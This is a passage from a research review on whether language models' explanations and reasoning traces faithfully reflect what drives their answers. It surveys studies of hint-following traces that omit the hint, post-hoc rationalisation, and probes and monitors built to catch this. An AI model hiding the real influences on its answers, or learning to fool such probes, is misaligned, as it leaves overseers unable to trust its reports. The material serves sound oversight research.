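Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that explanations did not improve predictions on a different kind of material, prompts from real conversations. They ran models on these prompts and used a version of Claude to look for unexpected behaviour and investigate its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

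The predictor reads the conversation and judges whether an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it made it at least 50 percentage points more or less frequent, and as not changing it if the frequency changed by at most 15 points. The edits that made little difference were ones the investigating model had considered promising, so they are hard to rule out at a glance.

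Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they behaved as they did. The researchers gave the explanations to five predictor models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Neither model's explanations improved predictions over reading the conversation alone.

### Why the results differ

The size of the change explains some of the disagreement. When Mayne and colleagues let the changed case differ from the original in up to three features, and then up to five, the NSG for Qwen3-32B fell. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained almost nothing on questions that language models had written freely, but gained 6 points when the original questions had only one or two facts added. But the size of the change cannot explain the result on real conversations, because renaming two parameters is a very small edit.

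Stronger predictors also gain less from explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. Gemini had fewer errors to begin with, but explanations also eliminated a smaller share of them, 23% compared with 34% for Qwen. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, however, the untrained explanations didn't help the weaker predictors either.

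The type of task probably matters most. A patient's profile has about ten named features, and a model can easily mention the two or three that count, while a long conversation contains far more possible causes of the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour that looked unexpected, where an ordinary-sounding explanation is especially likely to be wrong. Their predictors could read the model's whole response from the start, and that response may already have contained whatever the explanation would have added.

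Even within Mayne and colleagues' study, the average NSG ranged from 42.8% on diabetes cases to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was -30.4%, meaning predictors did better without its explanations. The positive overall result applies to typical decisions on structured cases, but a checker looking for faults more often deals with the kind of behaviour Karvonen and colleagues studied.

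### What a high score leaves open

An explanation can score well by giving a true rule that the model never applied. Suppose the system that picks the wordiest option faces 100 changed questions about floating and sinking, and the wordiest option is the right answer in 80 of them. A predictor who knows no physics guesses the system's choice correctly 50 times. The system never compares densities, but with the density argument the predictor works out the right answer every time and so matches the system's choice 80 times. The NSG is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 60%, well above the average for any model that Mayne and colleagues tested.

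The word-count explanation would score 100%, but the two explanations would tie without the 20 questions on which the two rules disagree. This is a good reason to include many cases where the model is wrong, as Poché and colleagues recommend.

Their experiments with a classifier of professional biographies show that the content of an explanation can matter little when the predictor knows the subject. One explanation method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as signs against "dentist". Predictors scored 71.2% with either method's explanations when telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. Telling predictors to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where predictors were less able to predict the model's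 output on their own.

A good explanation can also seem unhelpful when predicting the model's answer takes general knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply. Mayne and colleagues describe a case where a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the model did compare weights, a predictor still needs to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

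Some of the gain may come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When the model kept its original answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% of the time with one. Mayne and colleagues count this as a real benefit of explanations, and it may be. But any text that makes a predictor expect fewer changes would have a similar effect, including a bare endorsement such as "I am confident this is right". Such an endorsement would be a useful control here, as it is in studies of whether people catch errors.

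### Training explanations to predict behaviour

Developers can also use a score of how well an explanation predicts behaviour as a reward. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. They rewarded a reasoning trace if another model could tell from it what the answer would be without the cue. When a trace failed, the model rewrote it to mention the cue's influence, and the researchers trained on the rewritten version.

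This training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 35 points on a measure that combines detecting influence and avoiding false alarms. A separate version of the training used changed questions of a more general kind, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. For that version, Hase and Potts chose questions on which the model and the predictor disagreed about the right answer, so that a predictor could not succeed just by solving the question. The 35-point gain came from cues that argued for an option, and it did not carry over to cues that argued against one. The model seems to have learned mainly to report one kind of influence.

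Karvonen and colleagues trained models on tens of thousands of their prompt edits. When the models only had to say whether an edit would change their behaviour, the training carried over to conversations from another source and to planted cues. On the new conversations, the trained models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the transcript. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. The training apparently taught general patterns in how a model behaves, with no sign that the models had privileged access to their own workings.

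Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The larger Qwen model's accuracy at recognising when a planted cue had influenced its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. On new conversations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, which already did well from the conversation alone. The explanations gave specific causes in confident terms and were often wrong. Such training could therefore leave a capable checker worse off, even when tests with a weaker predictor show improvement.

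The largest gain comes from a narrower task. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to state rules for when it would refuse whole categories of request, and rewarded rules that matched its actual responses. On 400 new requests near the border between harmless and harmful, the NSG rose from -9% to 81%. Agreement between rules and behaviour also improved in two categories left out of training, hate speech and vulnerable audiences, although that agreement was measured by a panel of model judges like the one that supplied the reward.

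In a simpler experiment that allowed an exact check, the model had learned to produce coin flips for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. After training, it reported those biases more accurately. On ten coins left out of the training, the R² between reported and actual behaviour rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

Consistency can also improve because the behaviour changes to fit the explanation. When Pres and colleagues trained only the behaviour, attempts to obtain harmful responses succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%. But the rules became less useful for predicting refusals, with an NSG of -29%.

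Models also achieved consistency easily by claiming to follow a rule such as "be safe" in every situation. Almost any response fits that rule, so it predicts very little. To counter this, Pres and colleagues asked models to state what they would produce, what they would refuse and under what conditions. They also used judges with conflicting ethical views, who would be likely to interpret a vague rule differently. These measures still need training examples of both compliance and refusal. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that its responses gave the judges little reason to prefer a precise rule to a vague one.

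## What changes when a model has the answer before it reasons?

A model may have the answer before it reasons because someone put it in the prompt, or because the model settled on an answer early and kept writing. In both cases, the written steps seem to lead to the answer but may have started from it. A supplied answer is easier to study because researchers can run the same prompt with and without it. When the model settles on an answer early, they have to infer this from its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

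### Reasoning written towards a known answer

Developers who want to train a model to reason often have thousands of problems with known answers but no written solutions. A common remedy goes back to *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner:

1. The model tries to solve each problem step by step.
2. Where it fails, it gets the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads there.
3. The developers train it on the correct solutions of both kinds, then start again.

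This improved results on both symbolic and natural-language problems. But when the right answer is easy to guess, as with yes-or-no questions, many poor solutions also reach it, and *STaR* leaves open how to filter them out.

Lee and colleagues tested whether reaching the correct answer is enough to make a solution good training data. They used the 935 pairs of correct solutions that Qwen3-8B had written with and without seeing the answer. They trained one copy of the same model on the solutions written with the answer and another on those written without it, using identical settings. They tested both copies on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, without showing them any answers. They also trained other copies on solutions written under milder instructions.

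| What the prompt said when the model wrote the training solutions | Accuracy of the trained copy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Solve the problem (no answer given) | 95.1% |
| Here is the answer; write reasoning that arrives at it | 78.9% |
| Here is the answer; derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 90.7% |
| Here is the answer; use it only as a final check | 93.7% |

The untrained model scored 95.2%, so training on answer-blind solutions changed almost nothing, while training on solutions written towards the answer more than quadrupled the errors. The model could also see the answer in the last two rows, so most of the harm came from the instruction to arrive at it. Lee and colleagues trained the final-check copy with a slightly different set-up, and a single answer-blind run with that set-up scored 96.2%. Just showing the answer could therefore lower the score by about 2.5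 points instead of 1.4.

The loss in accuracy grew with difficulty. Accuracy did not fall on the easiest MATH-500 problems, but it fell by about 20 points on the two hardest levels and by 27 points (from 71.7% to 44.4%) on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). On programming problems, it fell by 9 to 10 points when the model had seen a reference solution. Lee and colleagues found no clear loss on two multiple-choice benchmarks, which they attribute to the small amount of derivation those questions need.

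The solutions written towards the answer were about 5,800 characters shorter on average than the answer-blind ones, so Lee and colleagues tested whether length explained the result. They cut each answer-blind solution to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another copy of the model on the shortened set. That copy scored 95.0%. When they repeated this control with solutions from GLM-Z1-9B, a model from another family, training on shortened solutions lowered the score by about 2 points, and training on solutions written towards the answer lowered it by about 10.

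### One early line

Much of the damage came from the line that first stated the answer. Lee and colleagues trained a copy only on the 438 solutions that stated the answer within the first fifth. It scored 64.2%, against 94.0% for a copy trained on answer-blind solutions to the same problems. When they deleted only the line where the answer first appeared, typically 1.4% of a solution's text, the score rose to 88.8%.

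The rest of each solution was evidently usable, even though the model already had the answer when it wrote it. An early conclusion that would not bother a reader can harm a model trained on the solution, probably because the model learns to state an answer before working it out.

The trained copy still tended to state its answer early on new problems, where it had no answer to copy. It stated its eventual answer within the first fifth of 49% of its traces, compared with 37% for the answer-blind copy. This exaggerates the difference, because the trained copy's traces were about 29% longer and so the first fifth contained more text. On problems that both copies solved, the gap shrinks from about 10 points to between 2 and 4 when measured over a fixed number of characters. The trained copy produced no usable answer within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind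 copy.

These results don't contradict the gains in *STaR*. Qwen3-8B was already so accurate on MATH-500 that it had little to gain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.4% after training on solutions written with the answer known, though answer-blind solutions raised it to 89.7%. *STaR* also shows the model the answer only for problems it has failed to solve. When Lee and colleagues imitated this method, adding the solutions to those problems lowered accuracy by 4.0 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.5 points for the DeepSeek model, compared with using the answer-blind solutions alone.

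Across eight models, the loss from writing towards the answer ranged from 1 to 30 points. The loss was generally larger for models where seeing the answer caused a bigger increase in how often they stated it early (a correlation of 0.96, though eight models is a small sample). Developers can measure this increase before they train anything.

### How much does a trace depend on the answer?

A trace can depend on the answer without stating it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces three measures of this dependence. Reverse chain-of-thought generation means writing a trace from a question and a finished answer. The questions in the paper were requests people had typed to chatbots, so each answer was a whole response instead of a single number.

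- **Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the trace, leaving out words already in the question.
- **Trajectory anchoring** is how much easier it becomes to predict each next word of the trace once a model can see the answer.
- **Probabilistic anchoring** is how much easier it becomes to predict the answer once a model has read the trace.

In symbols, let Q be the question, A the answer and R the trace. Let H be the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction for the next token. Trajectory anchoring is the average, over positions in the trace, of

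H(next token | Q, R so far) − H(next token | Q, A, R so far).

Let ℓ be the average log probability the model gives to each token of the answer. Probabilistic anchoring is

[ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / (−ℓ(A | Q)),

with negative values counted as zero. If ℓ is −2 from the question alone and −1.5 with the trace, the trace has removed a quarter of the surprise and scores 0.25.

Probabilistic anchoring has the same weakness as the scores for written rationales, because a sound argument also makes its conclusion easier to predict. Trajectory anchoring instead goes from the answer to the trace, so it comes closer to measuring whether the answer shaped the text. The table shows both measures, multiplied by 100, for traces by Qwen3-4B.

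| How the model wrote the trace | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| With the answer, no further instruction | 31.5 | 5.8 |
| With the answer, told not to reveal it until the end | 34.7 | 5.6 |
| With the answer, told so more forcefully | 34.7 | 5.5 |
| With the answer, following an abstract plan | 22.8 | 4.6 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased trajectory anchoring. The instruction leaves the answer in the prompt, where it can still influence every word. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it, much as a person who tries not to think of a white bear thinks of it more. This hypothesis predicts, for example, that a model told to hide the answer will attend more to it while writing, but they have not tested that.

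The increase is modest, about 10% for Qwen3-4B and about 2% for Qwen3-8B. An earlier version of the work used a different measure, and the increase on that measure did not hold up after recalibration. Peng and colleagues dropped it because it was sensitive to length and formatting and did not compare predictions with and without the answer. It is safer to conclude that the instruction fails to reduce the dependence than that it increases it.

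This appears to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that a model produced much better training data when told to derive the answer from scratch. However, the model here was told only to conceal the answer, not to derive it. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

Having the model write an abstract plan first worked better. The plan lists steps such as "calculate the ratio" without their results, and the model then writes the trace from it. The model can see the answer throughout, but it can follow the plan instead. Models trained on these traces did better than models trained on the others, including on multi-turn conversations, where the instruction to hide the answer had lowered scores.

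Every version made the model much worse at competition mathematics, though. Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems before training and between 33.3% and 44.2% afterwards. Some of the fall may not be due to showing the answer, because the training data contained little mathematics at that level and the comparison included no model trained on answer-blind traces.

### Swapping the answer

Replacing the visible answer with a different one is a more direct test. Suppose the prompt for the marble question gives "a cork" as the answer. A model that reasons from the question would still write that cork is lighter than water, so its trace would contradict the answer. If the model instead argues smoothly that cork sinks, its equally smooth argument for the marble is no evidence that the marble sinks.

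Peng and colleagues ran a version of this test. They kept the question, swapped the answer, had the model write a new trace, and measured how much the text changed. Measured by overlapping word sequences, where 1 would mean no overlap, the change was 0.812 with the ordinary prompt and 0.799 with the abstract plan. Measured by shared content words, it was 0.903 and 0.856. Swapping the answer therefore produced a largely different trace with either method, and the plan reduced the change only slightly.

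They give no figure for how much two traces differ when the answer stays the same, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the swap. They also do not report the test for the prompts that told the model to hide the answer, where it would have been most informative.

### When the model settles on an answer by itself

In ordinary use nobody gives the model the answer, but it may still settle on one well before its trace states it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares when these two events occur in nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers split each trace into steps and at each step applied the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state into probabilities for the next word. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and the trace as having arrived once the correct answer had appeared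 anywhere in the text.

The two labels agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement depended more on the task than on the model, ranging from 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on symbolic logic puzzles to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on planning puzzles. Of the 168,302 mismatches, 58.0% were what the researchers call confabulated steps, where the trace continues but the probability of the answer hardly changes. On one planning puzzle, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the right answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step, then wrote more than 30 further steps tracing the path to verify it.

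One of the method's three weaknesses for oversight is that it tracks only the correct answer. A model that has settled on a wrong answer therefore looks undecided, and those are the cases a checker most needs to find.

The definition of a confabulated step is also looser than the name suggests. The two labels must disagree and the probability must stay flat, but it need not be high. A step would also count if the trace had already named the right answer while the internal probability stayed near zero. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge, traces did tend to state the answer before the logit lens registered it. The researchers found an average probability of 0.85 across 1,704 confabulated steps, which fits their interpretation, but those steps are a small part of the total.

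Finally, the logit lens may detect when a model is about to write the answer, rather than when it first has the answer. In one algebra problem, Qwen2.5-14B wrote the decisive inequality, which gives a minimum of 16, while the probability of "16" was still zero. The probability jumped to 1 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16. Anyone reading the trace would have known the answer one step before the logit lens detected it.

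The paper also reports that traces improved accuracy most on the tasks with the lowest agreement, which would mean that traces reveal the least about a model's reasoning on the tasks where they help most. But that result depends on the planning puzzles, and excluding them changes the correlation from −0.42 to +0.09.

### Could the later text still check the answer?

A model may still test an answer in the text it writes after settling on it, and an answer that passes the test stays the same. The researchers respond that in 314 traces the answer never changed during the confabulated steps, whereas real checks would sometimes have found a mistake. But they had selected those steps because the probability stayed flat. If a check had found a mistake, the probability would have moved, and they would have put the step in another category.

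Removing the text is a better test. In the same study, cutting traces at these steps or corrupting them did little harm on average, though the results varied by task. Boppana and colleagues stopped traces once their probes could decode an answer with high confidence. This shortened the text by up to 80% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and by up to 30% on the graduate-level science questions, with similar accuracy.

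Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, trained models to leave out steps written after the model had committed to an answer. They trained a probe to recognise these steps, then gave no reward to responses that contained many of them. To stop the model from learning to fool the probe by changing its activations, they took the activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it read the same text. The unwanted steps fell by 11% to 100% across four benchmarks and two kinds of model, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Penalising length instead made the problem worse, so the improvement did not come only from shortening the text.

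If most of the removed text had been correcting mistakes, accuracy should have fallen. But a few corrections might not show up in an average. If late checks correct one answer in 200, removing them lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, which is too small a drop to detect on a typical benchmark.

Some late text does record a change of mind. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realisations almost only in responses where their probes also showed a large shift in the model's expected answer. Prompting a model to check its reasoning can raise or lower its accuracy. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tested this by adding a sentence to finished traces in which the model proposed to verify each step, then letting it continue. On 40 logical deduction problems, Qwen 3.5 9B improved from 27.5% to 77.5%. On the symbolic logic puzzles, where Llama 3.1 8B had already done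 well, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 65.0%.

The objection is therefore strongest for hard questions and much weaker for questions a model can answer from memory. A late check, like the density argument for the marble, may also help the checker even if the model had the answer without it.

### Hints that the trace never mentions

Sometimes a model takes its answer from the prompt, but its reasoning trace presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) called this motivated reasoning and tried to detect it from activations. They gave three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and the hint pointed to each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt marking the correct choice, or an earlier reply attributed to the model itself.

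The researchers labelled a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway, and resistant if it kept its own answer. Motivated and aligned responses both end in the hinted option, so the answer alone is not enough to distinguish them. For the expert and tag hints, the researchers also discarded traces that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

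They then trained probes to tell motivated responses from aligned ones, using the model's activations either just before the trace or at its end. They compared these probes with a reasoning monitor built on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which was given the prompt, the trace, the answer and a description of the hint. Probes using activations from before the trace did about as well as the monitor. Those using activations from the end did better, by a wide margin for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and a narrower one for Llama-3.1-8B.

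In a harder version of the test, the early probes had to distinguish motivated responses from all others, including resistant ones. Their AUC was between 65% and 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated response higher than a randomly chosen response of another kind, so guessing would give 50%. A developer could use such a probe to flag suspect questions before the model writes anything, but at this AUC it would make many mistakes.

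Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could tell which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on one set of questions with an expert's hint, a probe on a middle layer was right 99% of the time at the start of the trace. Its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing midway through the trace, then rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Probes could usually recover the hint even when the model had not followed it, so the signal at the end is not just the model's answer.

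The probes had an advantage over the monitor in this comparison because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples with the same model, dataset and type of hint, while the monitor had only written instructions. A larger monitor, or one given examples, might have done better.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. A model that already favours the hinted option will probably give an aligned response, while one that favours another option can only give a motivated or a resistant one. A probe could therefore separate many cases by detecting the model's initial preference rather than any rationalisation. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features the probes rely on or whether those features cause the model to follow the hint. They have not yet tested the probes on open-ended tasks or on influences subtler than a planted hint.

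## Can tests on reasoning traces tell genuine reasoning from rationalisation?

In most tests of reasoning traces, researchers change the trace, the prompt or the model and check whether the answer changes too. Damaging the written steps should usually damage the answer if the model used them to reach it, but should make little difference if the model wrote them to support an answer it already had.

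| Test | What researchers do | Result that counts as a sign of genuine reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Stop the trace partway and make the model answer at once | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replace the whole trace with an ellipsis | The answer changes |
| Removing a step | Delete one step and keep the rest | The answer changes |
| Inserting a mistake | Put an error into one step and let the model continue from there | The answer changes |
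| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Planting a hint | Add a cue to the prompt that changes the answer | The trace mentions the cue |
| Unlearning | Train the model to forget what a step states, then ask again | The answer changes |
| Handing over | Give the trace to another model | The other model reaches the answer |

### When the steps change and the answer does not

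Suppose a model writes the density argument as its trace for the marble question and answers C. Researchers cut the trace off after it gives the density of water, and the model still answers C, so it did not need the rest of the text. The model may have been rationalising, or it may have used the fact that glass is denser than water to choose C from the start, and then written down its real reason.

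Inserting a mistake can mislead researchers in another way. If they change the density of glass to 0.5, a model that follows the numbers will find that nothing on the list sinks. A model that has already settled on C will still answer C, but so will a model that notices the error and corrects it, as a careful reasoner should.

Removing one step is a weaker test than removing them all. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 models. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of school mathematics problems without a trace and 96% with one, so it seems to depend heavily on the trace. Yet deleting a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time, compared with 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini.

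Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi's steps are interchangeable, but redundancy could also explain the result. If one step works out that 3 × 4 = 12 and the next adds 5 to 12, deleting the first loses nothing because the second already contains the 12. Given just one step from its trace, Kimi reached the same answer 91% of the time. A single step can hardly contain a whole solution, so many steps may have revealed the answer, or Kimi may have solved the problem from scratch.

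Steps count as "decorative" when a model needs neither the trace nor any one step to reach its answer. In one example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about a film review that included the words "very, very slow", and any one of them was enough for the verdict "negative". Those steps may have been unnecessary, but nothing suggests they were false.

Researchers disagree on whether it is a good or bad sign when a model's answer stays the same after its reasoning is paraphrased. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, keep the meaning and expect the same answer, because a good reason should support the same answer however it is worded. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, describe rewording that may invert or distort the meaning, and treat a changed answer as evidence that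 the reasoning step mattered.

### Hints that traces leave out

The hint test examines the reasoning trace without editing it. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the trace reports the hint's influence.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier work that the paper cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that played on their tendency to agree with others and 35.5% of those that played on their tendency to stay consistent.

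These rates depend partly on how the traces are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning text but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress acknowledgements in their answers, though the gap may also arise because answers are usually shorter than traces. Either way, a checker who sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

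Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested three small models with three kinds of hint, and at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test in every setting. They then ran two other tests on the failed traces. When they replaced the trace with filler, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In the other test, which used unlearning, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces they could test passed.

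They also found that a hint can act through a trace that never mentions it. For example, a hint that the cork sinks might lead a model to write down a density of 1.9 for cork and then use that number to reach its answer. The model really would have used the written steps, but a checker could not tell why the number was wrong. The omission is therefore serious for oversight even if the trace passes other tests.

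Another part of their case is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B with 16 traces but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With the other two kinds of hint, extra traces barely raised it. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but 16 traces would give an 89% chance of at least one mention even if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, and a checker normally reads one trace.

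### Making a model forget a step

Tutek and colleagues introduced the unlearning test in 2025. Researchers adjust a model's weights to make it less likely to produce the content of one step of a trace, while a constraint limits other changes. They then repeat the original question and have the model answer without a trace. If the answer changes, the model was relying on what that step states. In the original version, the whole trace passes if the answer changes for at least one step.

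The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its trace. In those cases, removing the trace makes every model look as if it is rationalising. For example, a model that knows the density of glass might answer C immediately, and unlearning could show that the density it mentions afterwards was one of its actual reasons for that answer.

However, the test examines only what the trace mentions. A model that relies on both a fact and a hint can pass by stating only the fact. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that the test also works poorly for mathematics and code. A model reuses the same numbers and operators across calculations, so suppressing a "7" in one step may disrupt unrelated calculations without removing the knowledge behind that step.

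### Handing the trace to another model

If a trace contains real reasoning, another model should be able to use it. *Reasoning that Travels* examines when this works and what the second model gets from the trace. Three stronger models (the providers) wrote the traces, and four weaker ones (the receivers) were given them. All were open-weight models with at most 20 billion parameters.

The researchers divided each trace into ten parts of roughly equal length. A receiver saw the question with the first part, then with the first two, and so on up to the full trace. At each stage it worked in one of two ways:

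- In the immediate condition, the researchers marked the reasoning as finished, and the receiver had to answer from what it had.
- In the continued condition, they left the reasoning open, and the receiver could add to it before answering.

With full traces, the receivers did almost as well as the providers. The average gap was 0.2 percentage points on the AIME mathematics competition, 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. On their own, the receivers solved only 16% to 46% of the AIME problems, against 70% to 84% for the providers.

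This result is consistent with a successful transfer of reasoning, but also with receivers copying each provider's answer. To investigate, the researchers compared the point where a receiver first answered correctly with the point where the trace first stated the correct answer. They counted only cases where the provider was right and the receiver became right at some stage.

| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
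|---|---|---|---|
| First correct immediate answer came before the trace stated the answer | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| First correct answer after continued reasoning came before the trace stated the answer | 88.1% | – | 77.1% |

On AIME, 94.5% of first correct immediate answers came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. The four receivers also improved almost together, although one was about three times as accurate as another when working alone. Both findings suggest that the receivers were mostly copying the stated answer from the trace.

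When the receivers could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer, so the stated answer cannot explain them. But the figure seems to include problems that a receiver could solve without help, and each receiver had ten chances to reach a first correct answer. The researchers therefore looked at 494 cases where the receiver had failed without the trace but succeeded before the trace stated the answer. A language model sorted these cases by what the partial trace offered. In about 48%, the trace contained a way to approach the problem, such as a useful equation, and in 47% it contained intermediate results. The sorting was rough, since the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, but it suggests that partial traces often contained usable reasoning.

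The results on MMLU-Pro differ because its questions mostly test knowledge and list the possible answers. The receivers already differed in accuracy before they saw any of the trace, and their accuracy ranking stayed largely the same as they saw more of it. An early correct answer may therefore reflect what the receiver already knew and reveal little about the trace.

A ZebraLogic answer has many parts, such as who lives in each house and what pet they own. Checking a trace only for the complete answer misses any parts it leaks. When receivers first answered correctly, the trace already contained an average of 82.8% of the parts in the immediate condition, compared with 37.7% in the continued condition. Receivers in the continued condition therefore worked out more of the solution themselves.

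Even when reasoning passes from one model to another, the model that provided it may not have used it, just as the system in the marble question never used its density argument. The study warns against assuming that a useful trace is faithful.

Agreement among several models used as checkers can also mislead, because they may all have read the same answer in the trace. In one test, the researchers stopped a trace as soon as all four receivers agreed on an answer. On AIME, 66.9% of these agreements came after the trace had stated the correct answer. The share rose to 91.7% when the researchers required the agreement to last for two stages in a row.

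### Comparing the tests with expert labels

*FaithCoT-Bench* compares such tests with human judgements of individual traces. Shen and colleagues collected more than 1,000 traces from four models answering questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful and settled disagreements by discussion.

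The table shows how well four tests agreed with these labels. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each average covers 16 results, one for each combination of model and subject.

| Test | Average kappa | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting mistakes | 0.20 | -0.15 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.14 | -0.17 | 0.36 |
| Removing steps | 0.09 | -0.16 | 0.46 |
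| Cutting short | 0.06 | -0.15 | 0.39 |
| Random guessing | -0.06 | -0.21 | 0.07 |

Many of the results are close to zero, and some are negative. Random guessing produced values as low as -0.21, so small differences between tests mean little. Inserting mistakes did best on the algebra questions, where each step tends to depend on the one before. Language models that read the whole trace and judged its faithfulness did much better, with a kappa of 0.30 to 0.67 on logic and algebra.

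But we can't use the labels to decide which test is right. The specialists looked for visible signs such as skipped steps, the most common fault, or an explanation that argued for only one option. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by reading therefore applies to them too. A language model that judges traces has access to the same signs, which may be why its judgments match the specialists'. The tests that change a trace measure something else, so their results could differ from the labels and still be right.

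Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that the faithfulness labels also correlate with whether the answer is correct. In the version of the data they analysed, 69% of the unfaithful traces led to wrong answers, though the counts in Shen and colleagues' paper give 52%. Flagging a trace as unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.696, at least as high as any of the automatic measures they compared it with. A test could therefore appear to detect unfaithfulness when it mainly detects wrong answers.

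A score based on removing steps did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.349, because traces labelled unfaithful depended more on their individual steps than faithful ones did. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, while a model that is rationalising depends more on its text. This would also help explain Kimi-K2.5's results, though they have not tested it directly.

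The model judge, GPT-4o-mini, did better than the other measures, with an AUC of 0.782. Its AUC was 0.830 on right answers but only 0.679 on wrong ones. None of the automatic measures was detectably better than chance on wrong answers, which a checker most needs to examine.

Some rationalisations may leave no visible sign. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly chose E on an algebra problem. After a hint towards B, the correct option, it wrote a sound derivation of B without mentioning the hint. A reader could reasonably accept the derivation, but would not learn that the model had failed to find it without the hint.

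Researchers also have to be careful how they create rationalisations to study. Angdembay and colleagues told models to answer first and justify afterwards, then trained probes to recognise the resulting traces. These probes did not work on the traces that specialists had labelled, but probes trained on traces in which an unmentioned hint had changed the answer worked in some cases.

### Does improving one score improve the others?

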